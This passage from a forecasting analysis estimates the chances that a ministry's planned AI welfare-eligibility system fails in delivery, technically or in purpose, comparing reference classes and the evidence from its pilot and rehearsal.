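The pilot is weaker evidence about delivery than about the technical test, because it covered only ten of the 200 offices and gave them extra support. The rehearsal counts for more than the pilot because it involved every office, and Honduras's poor rehearsal in 2025 was an accurate warning. The ratio for the rehearsal assumes that the forecaster already knows the pilot went well, because the calculation could otherwise count the same evidence twice.

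The paper procedure protects claimants when the software fails but does not prevent the failure, so it has no effect on the first two forecasts. It does improve the forecast of whether the system will serve its purpose, since staff who can decide a claim by hand are better able to correct a wrong recommendation. A sensible minister might respond to the poor rehearsal by postponing the launch, which would fail the delivery test but spare many people a wrongful refusal.

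The ranges come from applying the same ratios to both ends of each starting interval, so they do not reflect uncertainty in the ratios themselves, which is large. The forecast chance of a delivery failure falls from 71 to 55 per cent if better software and permanent staff halve the odds, and rises to 83 per cent if the true combined ratio is twice what the table assumes.

### The same forecast from another reference class

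If the forecaster starts instead from the World Bank's failure rate for e-government projects, which is one in three, the starting odds are 0.5. Multiplying by the same delivery ratios gives odds of 0.7, or a 41 per cent chance of failure instead of 71. The whole 30-point difference comes from the choice of reference class, since the facts about the ministry are the same.

Using the World Bank's rate does not change the forecast of whether an AI system will achieve its purpose, because it happens to equal the election rate. But both rates may be poor matches for AI systems. The election verdicts were mostly based on how fast votes were counted or whether tally sheets were published, and neither resembles a wrongful refusal. Among the few government AI systems with a usable result, three of four disappointed. Starting from that 75 per cent rate gives a 67 per cent chance that a system will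 fail to achieve its purpose, with a range from 22 to 93 per cent.

| Reference class | Delivery failure | Purpose failure |
|---|---|---|
| Election technology | 71% | 25% |
| World Bank e-government projects | 41% | 25% |
| Four government AI systems | – | 67% |

Error rates from proxy means tests cannot replace the 33 per cent in the calculation, because they measure mistakes about households rather than failed projects. These tests, the method behind Kenya's system, estimate a household's income from its possessions and other visible features. Lighthouse Reports cites a study of four countries in which the tests wrongly classed between 44 and 71 per cent of poor households as not poor. Error rates this high suggest that the purpose test may be easy to pass. If clerks now miss 60 per cent of eligible families and the new system misses 50, it passes but still refuses half the people it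 should help.

For delivery, the election rate deserves somewhat more weight than the World Bank's because this ministry has promised a national launch by a fixed date. On the other hand, the benefit systems in Togo, Kenya and South Africa all went into service, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because journalists and courts seldom examine systems that never started. A forecast of about 55 per cent seems reasonable, with a range from 35 to 85.

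The forecast for technical failure should come down a little, to perhaps 40 per cent with a range from 25 to 65, because today's models avoid some of the software faults in the election record. Rates of failure to achieve the system's purpose vary so much across the available reference classes that the evidence supports no forecast more precise than about 50 per cent, with a range from 20 to 80. The ministry could narrow that range more cheaply than the other two by having reviewers check 1,000 of its current decisions before it signs the contract.
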